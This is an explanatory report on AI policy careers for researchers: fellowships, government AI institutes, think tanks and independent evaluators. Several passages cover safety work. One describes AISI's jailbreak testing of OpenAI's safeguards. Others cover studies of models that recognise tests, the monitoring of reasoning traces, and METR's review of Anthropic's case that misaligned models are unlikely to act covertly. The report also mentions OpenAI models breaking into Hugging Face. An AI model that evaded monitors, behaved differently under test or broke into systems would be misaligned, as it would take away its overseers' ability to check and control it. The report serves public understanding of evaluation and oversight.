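GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* runs from 18 January to 9 April and pays $21,000, about $1,750 a week, plus help with travel. Fellows must be in Washington and already have the right to work in the US. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is easier for foreigners because it includes sponsorship for a three-month visa. GovAI sometimes adjusts the terms for senior academics who can't leave for a season.

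The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, has a similar three-month fellowship. The National Academies' Mirzayan Fellowship, which is older and open to early-career people in all fields of science, lasts 12 weeks and pays $11,000. That is about $920 a week in Washington, so it suits people with savings or a university that will top up the stipend.

A research fellowship is the easiest of the three designs to explain on an academic CV, since it can end in a paper. It also teaches the least about government. A fellow at an institute can spend three months on a proposal for testing AI models without learning that the agency concerned has no budget for tests, which a placement fellow would probably hear about in the first week.

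### Secondments and sabbaticals

A seconded national expert works in an EU institution while the home employer continues to pay the salary. Under the European Commission's long-standing rules, a secondment initially lasts between six months and two years and can be extended, normally to a total of no more than four years. Experts need at least three years' relevant experience and must normally be nationals of an EU or EFTA country. The Commission directs their work and usually pays them a daily allowance. Experts may not act for their home employer during the secondment.

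Most of these experts come from ministries and national regulators, although the rules also allow secondments from universities and non-profit research organisations. A ministry that lends someone to the Commission gets back an official who understands how it works, but a university loses a teacher and perhaps the holder of a large grant, and may see little benefit when the person returns. An academic who wants a secondment to the AI Office may therefore find it harder to get their university's approval than the Commission's.

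In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a university lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The agency and the university negotiate who pays. The National Science Foundation has long used these assignments to fill many of its grant-management jobs, though in 2025 it planned to cut the number of assignments sharply. An assignment suits a professor who wants to work on, say, model testing at NIST and then return to their university laboratory.

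UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has run policy fellowships that place academics in a government department for about a year, with some months before and after to prepare and follow up. Doctoral students with research-council funding can spend three months at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, where they typically write a short briefing for members of both Houses.

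A sabbatical gives the researcher the most freedom. The university pays some or all of the salary, and the host can't assign work the researcher hasn't agreed to. But most academics have to wait several years for one, and universities usually expect them to come back afterwards.

Some programmes require no leave. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* pays $5,000 for part-time work between 30 September 2026 and 28 February 2027, during which each fellow tries to get one policy idea adopted. Horizon's remote Career Accelerator runs from September to May. It accepts professors and graduate students who want to do policy projects alongside their research, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Either programme lets researchers find out whether policy work suits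 them before they commit to a full year.

### How many fellows stay in policy

More than 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, according to the call that Binghamton University reprinted. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for potential donors, put the figure at 100% when fewer people had finished. TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy.

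These figures are closer than they look, because Horizon's includes policy jobs outside government. Counted the same way, TechCongress's would be about two-thirds, or close to 100% if policy jobs at technology companies are included. Both programmes also compile their own figures and use them to attract applicants and donors.

The bigger difficulty is self-selection. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and the programmes then choose the keenest of them. TechCongress selects partly on candidates' potential for leadership in technology policy and how they plan to use the fellowship in their careers. A high share of alumni in policy jobs therefore partly reflects the programmes' skill at choosing people who were heading there anyway. Mlcek, for example, had worked in Congress before becoming a fellow.

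A fairer test would compare fellows with finalists who only just missed a place. Suppose 90% of fellows and 60% of those finalists were in policy jobs two years later. The programme could then take credit for about 30 percentage points, and perhaps for helping some of the other fellows get policy jobs sooner. None of the published figures includes such a comparison, though the programmes presumably keep records of their finalists and could make one.

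Founders Pledge also reports that fellows credited Horizon with influencing their decision to enter public service. Their accounts are some evidence of its effect, because people usually know whether they had another job lined up. But the fellows may have been inclined to credit a programme that had just paid them and introduced them to their employers.

The best evidence of whether hosts value fellows is whether they hire them. Agreeing to host a fellow proves little, because the office gets a full-time expert whose salary somebody else pays, whereas a permanent job comes out of the office's own budget. The Washington Examiner reports that many Horizon fellows receive permanent offers from their hosts or from elsewhere in government, including one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the data scientist at the export-control agency. This is fairly good evidence that hosts find fellows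 useful, though it doesn't show that the resulting policy was any better.

### The dispute over who pays for fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI companies, also had an Open Philanthropy fellow, who had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

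Critics complained of a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's profile of Horizon, notes that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. Critics also feared that fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

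Open Philanthropy published its grants to Horizon on its website, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert seems too strong. But a visitor meeting an adviser in a Senate office had no easy way of knowing who paid the adviser.

Two years later the Washington Examiner criticised Horizon on nearly opposite grounds. It pointed out that Horizon's early money came from supporters of effective altruism. Many people in that movement think badly managed AI could be catastrophic and favour strict controls on chip exports to China. While Republican senator Jim Banks was hosting a Horizon fellow, his office and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren's jointly wrote letters questioning the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips.

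Critics have accused Horizon of protecting AI companies and of helping to restrict the largest chipmaker's sales. Both accusations could be true, since AI developers and chipmakers want different things from export policy. But the shift from one accusation to the other suggests that critics were reasoning more from Horizon's donors than from anything they had seen a fellow do.

There is little evidence that the fellow in Banks's office helped to shape the bill, and the office didn't respond when the Examiner asked. National security hawks in Congress supported export controls for their own reasons, and an office that already cares about chips is likely to pick a fellow who does too. The Senate added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final one, so any work the fellow did on it did not change the law.

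Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and that hosts direct all the fellows' work. The Examiner found nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which supports the claim of political balance. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

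The fact that hosts direct the fellows' work answers only part of the objection. A sponsor that chooses the fellows can have influence without giving them instructions. Horizon says it doesn't screen for ideology, but people who apply to a fellowship about emerging technology will tend to think the subject is urgent. Fellows also have to find another job within a year or two, and some of the think tanks that might hire them depend on the same donors. A fellow who follows every instruction from a senator could still be reluctant to write a memo that those donors would dislike.

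The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, supports fellowships in principle but wants stronger safeguards. In testimony, it complained about the lack of official records on congressional fellows and the lack of a disclosure requirement that would reveal conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton, who directs its work on Congress, told the Examiner that it was improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

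Some programmes have their own conflict-of-interest rules. TechCongress requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict, covering their past, present and future activities, paid or unpaid, and the financial interests of a partner or dependants. Fellows must also follow House and Senate ethics rules. These checks cover the fellow's interests, but most of the dispute is about the sponsor's.

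The funding has become somewhat more varied since 2023, but it is not much easier to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of the grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which both manage funds for individual donors. Tax filings don't have to name those donors.

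Demand for outside experts hasn't fallen. For 2026–27, AAAS introduced a group of fellows specifically for AI in the legislative branch, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS has faced a similar dispute because Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies helped fund an earlier group of its AI fellows in Congress.

Congress could avoid much of the problem by paying for its own experts. It funded an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in November 2026 to revive the office, and that earlier attempts had failed. Until one succeeds, congressional offices that want a machine-learning specialist but can't afford one will probably keep accepting people paid by someone else.

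Researchers would be sensible to find out who funds a fellowship before applying, and to tell the host office who the funder is. Anyone who would be embarrassed by press coverage linking them to the funder would do better to choose another programme.

### What a year away does to a research career

A congressional fellow has very little time for research. TechCongress doesn't allow remote participation because fellows have to attend hearings and votes. 80,000 Hours warns of long hours and burnout in government work generally. Ethics rules can also limit payments for articles and speeches. A laboratory head would have to find someone else to supervise students and manage grants, and a nearly finished paper may be out of date if it is set aside for nine months.

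A congressional fellowship can associate a researcher with one party long after it ends. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and 80,000 Hours advises that association with one party can close off many posts with the other. This risk is smaller in an agency or at a research institute. A scientist who later wants to advise governments of either party should consider it before joining a committee's majority or minority staff.

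TechCongress alumni are split roughly equally between government, civil society and industry, so almost none have gone back to university research. Perhaps few wanted to return, or a year without publications may have made it hard. The figures don't show which. Researchers who are sure they want to go back have a strong reason to prefer a secondment or a sabbatical, where the employer agrees to the return beforehand.

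A fellowship is probably least disruptive between a PhD and the next job, when nobody has to hold a post open and there are no students to hand over. Assistant professors should ask whether their university will stop the tenure clock, and get the answer in writing. Researchers in industry are more likely to lose money than standing, and they may have to sell shares or give up a consultancy to satisfy the conflict-of-interest rules.

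Researchers who return from a fellowship or secondment have learned things that are hard to pick up from papers, such as how little time officials have to read research. This could help them choose better research questions.

Applicants have months to plan before a fellowship starts. Those who applied to Horizon by August 2026 were due to hear by about the end of November. Those accepted would train part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and start work in summer 2027. TechCongress will next accept applications in summer 2027, for fellowships that begin in January 2028.

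## Technical jobs in government

Fellows usually leave government after a year or two, while permanent technical staff stay on to test models, review company submissions and advise on next steps. Three employers matter most to machine-learning researchers: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its smaller US counterpart in the Department of Commerce, and the EU's AI Office. AISI and the US centre can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, but the AI Office can demand access and penalise a company that refuses.

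The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### Size, money and powers

The US budget in the table comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, which says the budget is about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, gives AISI's staff numbers and the AI Office's budget. The office's staff numbers come from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which reports a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament.

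| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250, some 90 of them technical (August 2025) | "Tiny", with no permanent director | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (mid-2026) |
| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand information and model access, order changes and impose fines |
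| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By agreement | Compulsory since August 2026, though lawyers dispute whether this covers models still in testing |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's science department but works much like a research laboratory. Its mid-2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes jobs on a team that studies whether tests still work when models can recognise them. Staff use reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out an answer) from several laboratories to compare how easily outsiders can monitor different companies' models. They also examine models' internal workings for signs of bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and review companies' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Scientists design the experiments and write them up, while engineers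 build the software to run them at scale.

AISI is also about to get more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October for testing, research and technical standards.

Most people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but the unit is understaffed. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives an even lower staff count than the Commission does. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the office's compliance and safety units need at least 200 people.

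Several other countries have institutes too, including Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. They are mostly smaller, and some are part of an existing research body. Singapore's, for example, is at a university, which may suit an academic who doesn't want to become a civil servant.

### A model test that needs the company's consent

In May 2025 AISI researchers began testing safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They wanted to know whether a user could get past the safeguards and obtain help with biological weapons. OpenAI described the work that September.

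1. OpenAI gave the testers prototype safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the hidden reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations for danger.
2. The testers looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.
3. OpenAI responded to some of the reports by changing its software, retraining its filters or adjusting how it enforced its rules.
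4. It released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

AISI's staff chose their attacks and judged how serious the weaknesses were. OpenAI decided what to fix and when to release the products, and British ministers could not have stopped the release.

This is better evidence of influence than most advisers can show, because OpenAI itself listed changes it had made in response. Still, the company had an interest in appearing cooperative, and its own testers might have found some of the same weaknesses.

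When a test depends on a company's consent, the company can refuse the next one, so testers have some reason to avoid embarrassing it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also does joint research with developers, and has announced an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind. A scientist might work with a company's staff on one project and have to criticise its safety case in another.

### A request for information backed by law

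The AI Act gives its enforcement powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office. The Commission can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model directly or through outside experts (Article 92), and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Article 93). It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

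Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced the requests without naming the companies. In October she said they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

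Technical staff can turn a vague duty into questions that are hard to evade, such as how many times a company ran a test and what access it gave outside testers. They can then tell whether a result missing from the answers matters. If the answers aren't good enough, they can recommend that the Commission evaluate the model, which it can do only after consulting the member states' AI Board. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to let the company respond to its findings, and the company can then challenge the fine in court. So a researcher's reasoning has to convince lawyers and perhaps judges as well as other researchers.

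| Decision | Test by agreement (AISI) | Enforcement (AI Office) |
|---|---|---|
| What to test or ask | Technical staff, within the access the company allows | Technical and legal staff, with approval from senior officials |
| Whether the company cooperates | The company | The company, but it risks a fine if it refuses |
| Whether the safeguards are good enough | Technical staff give a view; the company decides | Staff assess; the Commission decides |
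| Whether the model stays on the market | The company | The company, unless the Commission intervenes |
| Mission and budget | Ministers | The Commission, with the Parliament and member states controlling the budget |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has the legal power to evaluate models before release, but the dispute over the Act's research exemption leaves the extent of that power unclear. AISI can test an unreleased model if the developer agrees, whether or not that dispute is settled.

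### Salaries

AISI publishes its salaries, which combine ordinary civil service pay with a "technical allowance". The employer also contributes 28.97% of the base to a pension.

| AISI level | Total salary | Base included in the total | Employer's pension contribution, on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £37,150 | About £10,800 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £44,195 | About £12,800 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £58,040 | About £16,800 |
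| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £71,525 | About £20,700 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £71,525 | About £20,700 |

The mid-2026 advertisement expected to hire at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for an exceptional candidate.

AI Office vacancies have offered about $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer. EU staff pay a relatively low EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, which raises their take-home pay. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, so some of Horizon's rapid-response fellows earn more than the permanent staff they work with.

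Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and a few have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions. At the exchange rate Transformer used, $1 million is about £740,000, which is roughly eight times a Level 4 salary at AISI and five times the top of its pay scale.

Few researchers could get one of those offers, so most applicants would give up less than the figures suggest. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector. A postdoc might earn more by moving to AISI. The pay gap mainly affects people who have trained the largest models, and they are often the ones who can spot what a company has left out of its answers.

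### Citizenship, clearance and hiring time

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most open nationality rules. Its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* page says the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

Security vetting limits which jobs foreign researchers can get. The mid-2026 post at the AI Security Institute (AISI) required only a basic check and a criminal record check, but AISI strongly preferred people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, which usually takes at least two years of recent residence in the UK. AISI's 2025 *Research Scientist* advertisement, for work on chemical and biological risks, was open only to certain nationalities and required Developed Vetting, a much higher level that usually takes ten years or more of UK residence.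 A researcher who has just moved from Toronto could therefore study deceptive models at AISI, but probably not chemical and biological risks.

The AI Office hires only EU citizens, which excludes British and American researchers. It also faces pressure to balance nationalities. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, thinks this reflects an unspoken political wish rather than a formal rule. In the US, federal jobs normally require citizenship, and classified work requires a security clearance, which can take months.

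AISI candidates may face up to six stages: a CV review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. At the AI Office, hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute.

Senior posts have taken much longer to fill. The AI Office's safety unit had no head from June 2024 until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, was appointed (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The job involved leading its scientific work on general-purpose models, especially testing, according to the advertisement that Euronews quoted. The University of Oxford's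 *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the choice as enforcement was beginning, about 20 months after the deadline, which is longer than most strong candidates can wait.

### Shares, publishing and leaving for industry

The main restrictions on these jobs come from general rules for public employees, and contracts can add to them.

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
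| Shares in AI companies | Staff declare relevant holdings and stay out of decisions that could affect their value | Staff can't work on matters that affect their own finances; there is an exemption for up to $15,000 of a company's publicly traded shares | Staff can't hold an interest in a company the Commission supervises if it could impair their independence |
| Publishing | Needs the employer's agreement | Needs the agency's approval for official work | Staff give notice before publishing on EU matters, and the institution has 30 working days to object |
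| Leaving for industry | Some jobs need approval, generally for a year after leaving and two years for the most senior people | Staff can usually join a company but can never represent it to the government on a specific case they worked on | Staff report new jobs for two years, and the institution can forbid one that conflicts with its interests |

The rules on shares matter most to people who come from AI companies, since their holdings may be worth many years of a government salary. They could keep the shares if they didn't work on their former employer's models, but a tester who can't test one company's models is much less useful, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. In the US, officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can apply to defer the capital gains tax.

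None of the three systems fully prevents conflicts of interest over future jobs. AISI's staff include people who came from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of their colleagues will presumably leave to join those companies. A ban on such moves might protect independence, but it would put off many of the people these bodies most need.

AISI offers the best prospects for publishing. It advertises opportunities to publish and has released results on politically sensitive subjects. One study found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But some findings go only to companies, officials or allied governments, so a scientist can't expect every project to lead to a paper.

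### Political changes in 2025 and 2026

A government can change what its technical staff work on without replacing them. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who wanted to study bias in models then had less reason to apply.

AISI's scientific leadership has also changed. In November 2026, its careers page described Geoffrey Irving, who had left DeepMind to join AISI, as its former chief scientist and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as its former research director. The page listed no open technical roles, although the new £120 million may lead to more hiring.

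The US centre has been much less stable. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, head of the standards agency NIST, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

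The White House then became more involved in the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

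Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and more money, which would help because its budget is only $10 million. Both could happen, but the critics' worry seems more pressing because outsiders have no way to check whether anyone has changed the findings of a centre that publishes nothing.

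Politics has mainly affected the AI Office's resources and pace. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. By mid-2026 it had just over 140, so it had either missed its target or lost staff while it was hiring. At least two had moved to AISI in 2025. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that shortages of staff and money and fears about European competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

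### Influence inside government, and what it costs

The strongest argument for taking one of these jobs is that a researcher who waits for an incident may be hired too late to influence what follows. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information the next month. The office takes months to hire anyone, so a researcher who applied on the day of the break-in would have been too late to help write those requests. The few dozen people already in the safety unit were in a position to shape the questions.

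AISI has a similar advantage with ministers. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could improve faster than people can control it. *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report, says he cited an AISI finding that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve AI, had sped up sharply in recent months. De Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's two directors, dated their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the day before the speech. Burnham's office had presumably planned the speech by then, so the letter probably supported a decision he had already made. Still, few outside researchers could get a finding into a prime minister's speech that quickly.

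Researchers who take these jobs also lose much of their freedom to speak publicly. Uuk, who works for a nonprofit, told a reporter that he found it hard to understand why the AI Office was "much less ambitious" than AISI. An employee of the office could hardly have said so in public. In Washington, the former officials who described the centre's new reporting line asked for anonymity to protect people who still worked there.

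Staff can argue internally, but they don't choose which findings the public sees. This matters less to someone who wants better tests than to someone who thinks a government's whole approach to AI is wrong, who would probably have more effect as an outside critic. Improving tests requires access to models and to the officials who use the results, and a government job can provide both.

At the end of 2026, the AI Office offers the most legal power and AISI the best conditions for research. The US centre is harder to recommend, although that could change quickly. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its members will need technical evidence, and the centre's remaining staff may be better placed than outsiders to provide it.

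Before accepting a post, researchers should ask who approves publications and how often that person has refused. They should also work out what they would do if the mission changed. Those who resign can criticise the government again, but they still can't reveal what a company showed them in confidence.

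## Think tanks, independent evaluators and governance jobs at AI companies

Researchers can also work on AI policy full-time without joining a government. Think tanks develop proposals and try to get officials to adopt them. Independent evaluators and AI companies employ people to judge whether a model is safe enough.

### A think-tank proposal that reached Congress

Smugglers can evade US export controls on AI chips by buying them where sales are legal and shipping them on to China. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which proposed building security features into the chips. Aarne and Asher Brass then worked out one such feature in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

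A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

**maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks also cause delays. The method therefore works better for clearing honest owners than for catching smugglers, and it fails if somebody extracts the key.

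Think-tank staff normally brief congressional offices in private before a bill like the Chip Security Act appears. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced that bill in May 2025, and it would have required location verification on export-controlled chips. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House. In July the White House told agencies in its AI plan to explore location verification.

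Other people were pushing for the same thing. Bill Foster, one of the House sponsors, is a physicist who has designed chips and could understand signal delays without a think tank's help. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 had alarmed many in Congress who already wanted tighter controls. Nvidia objected that tracking features would make its chips less secure. Yet in December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from similar delays.

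Congress didn't pass the bill that year. As with the EU's compute threshold, researchers probably supplied the method, in this case more than a year before the bill. The political support came mostly from rivalry with China.

### Five institutes and their money

The staff numbers below are approximate.

| Institute | Staff | Main income | Outlook | Technical people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | About 2,000, few of them on AI | US government contracts; philanthropy for much of its AI work | National security | Engineers and scientists in many fields |
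| CSET, at Georgetown University | Several dozen | Philanthropy, starting with $55 million from Open Philanthropy | Security and competition with China | Data scientists who work with policy analysts |
| GovAI | About 30 researchers in 2025 | Philanthropy, largely Coefficient Giving | Risks from advanced AI | Some machine-learning researchers among social scientists |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | A few dozen | The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity | Fairness and public accountability | Mostly social scientists and lawyers |
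| Institute for Progress (IFP) | A few dozen | Philanthropy, including Coefficient Giving | Faster innovation and construction | A few engineers, including Tim Fist |

The institutes differ more in their politics than in their funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported all of them except the Ada Lovelace Institute. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that year, but RAND has advised the government for decades, so officials may well have asked for its help regardless of the funding.

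A machine-learning researcher will have more technical colleagues at RAND or CSET than at the Ada Lovelace Institute, where they might be one of very few people who can say whether a proposed audit would work. Many people enter these institutes through fellowships.

### Are there too many researchers and too few advocates?

Some advocates think the field already has too many people writing papers. A 2025 count, based on organisations' websites and LinkedIn, found about 203 full-time AI governance researchers in the US and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It left out government employees, most professors and people who work on technical alignment.

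One argument for moving from research to advocacy is that research rarely changes policy unless someone takes it to policymakers, so each extra paper is worth little when there are few advocates to use it. If ten researchers became advocates, the number of advocates would rise by 18% and the number of researchers would fall by only 5%. Researchers do some advocacy, but they get less practice than full-time advocates and may overestimate the effect of their work with officials. One proposed test is to ask which officials a researcher has spoken to this month and what those officials will now do differently.

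The person who made the count ran an advocacy group that had trouble raising money, and classified people after a quick look at their profiles. The ratio is also out of date. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. But this opposition gives people who want stricter rules more reason to hire advocates.

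A common reply is that advocates need something specific to ask for. A senator's office that wants to stop smuggling can't invent location verification. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) doesn't discuss this ratio, but it gives another reason for more research, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. More advocates wouldn't help a legislator decide which test to require if no good test exists.

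Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, is closer to the advocates. He is optimistic that researchers can build the technical means to manage the pace of AI, and thinks the missing parts are political will and legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves.

The right balance between research and advocacy probably depends on the policy. Advocates can push for rules on reporting safety incidents now, while a legal limit on how likely a model is to deceive people would need years of research first. Few machine-learning researchers would make unusually good lobbyists, so most would probably do better to keep doing research and spend more time with the officials who might use it.

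### What METR saw and concluded in October 2026

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. Like AISI, it needs a company's consent, so it negotiates the terms of each review. Its review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how important those terms are.

The August report contains more than 60 pages on misalignment, the problem of models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Its argument has several parts:

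- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm that remains.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling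 out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A conclusion that a model is safe because its abilities are limited offers little reassurance about more capable successors, and Anthropic releases new models every few months.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. However, it had left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and those examples made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check this because they haven't seen the examples.

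### More access and more redactions

The terms changed while METR was finishing that review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that the team's six members also got company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

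On 5 November 2026 METR published two documents on whether AI was speeding up AI research: *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| | October review | November documents |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other data |
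| What Anthropic could remove | Any passage, or the whole review | Non-public information |
| What it removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its assessment |
| METR's conclusion | The risk was low, but the evidence was inadequate for ruling out misalignment | The risk from the July models was low, but they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

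METR saw far more the second time, but the public got less of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its research speed would help its rivals. METR could still say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material.

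Public and private evidence can differ in small but important ways. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version described the speed-up of Anthropic's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

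### Who pays METR, and what a bad finding can do

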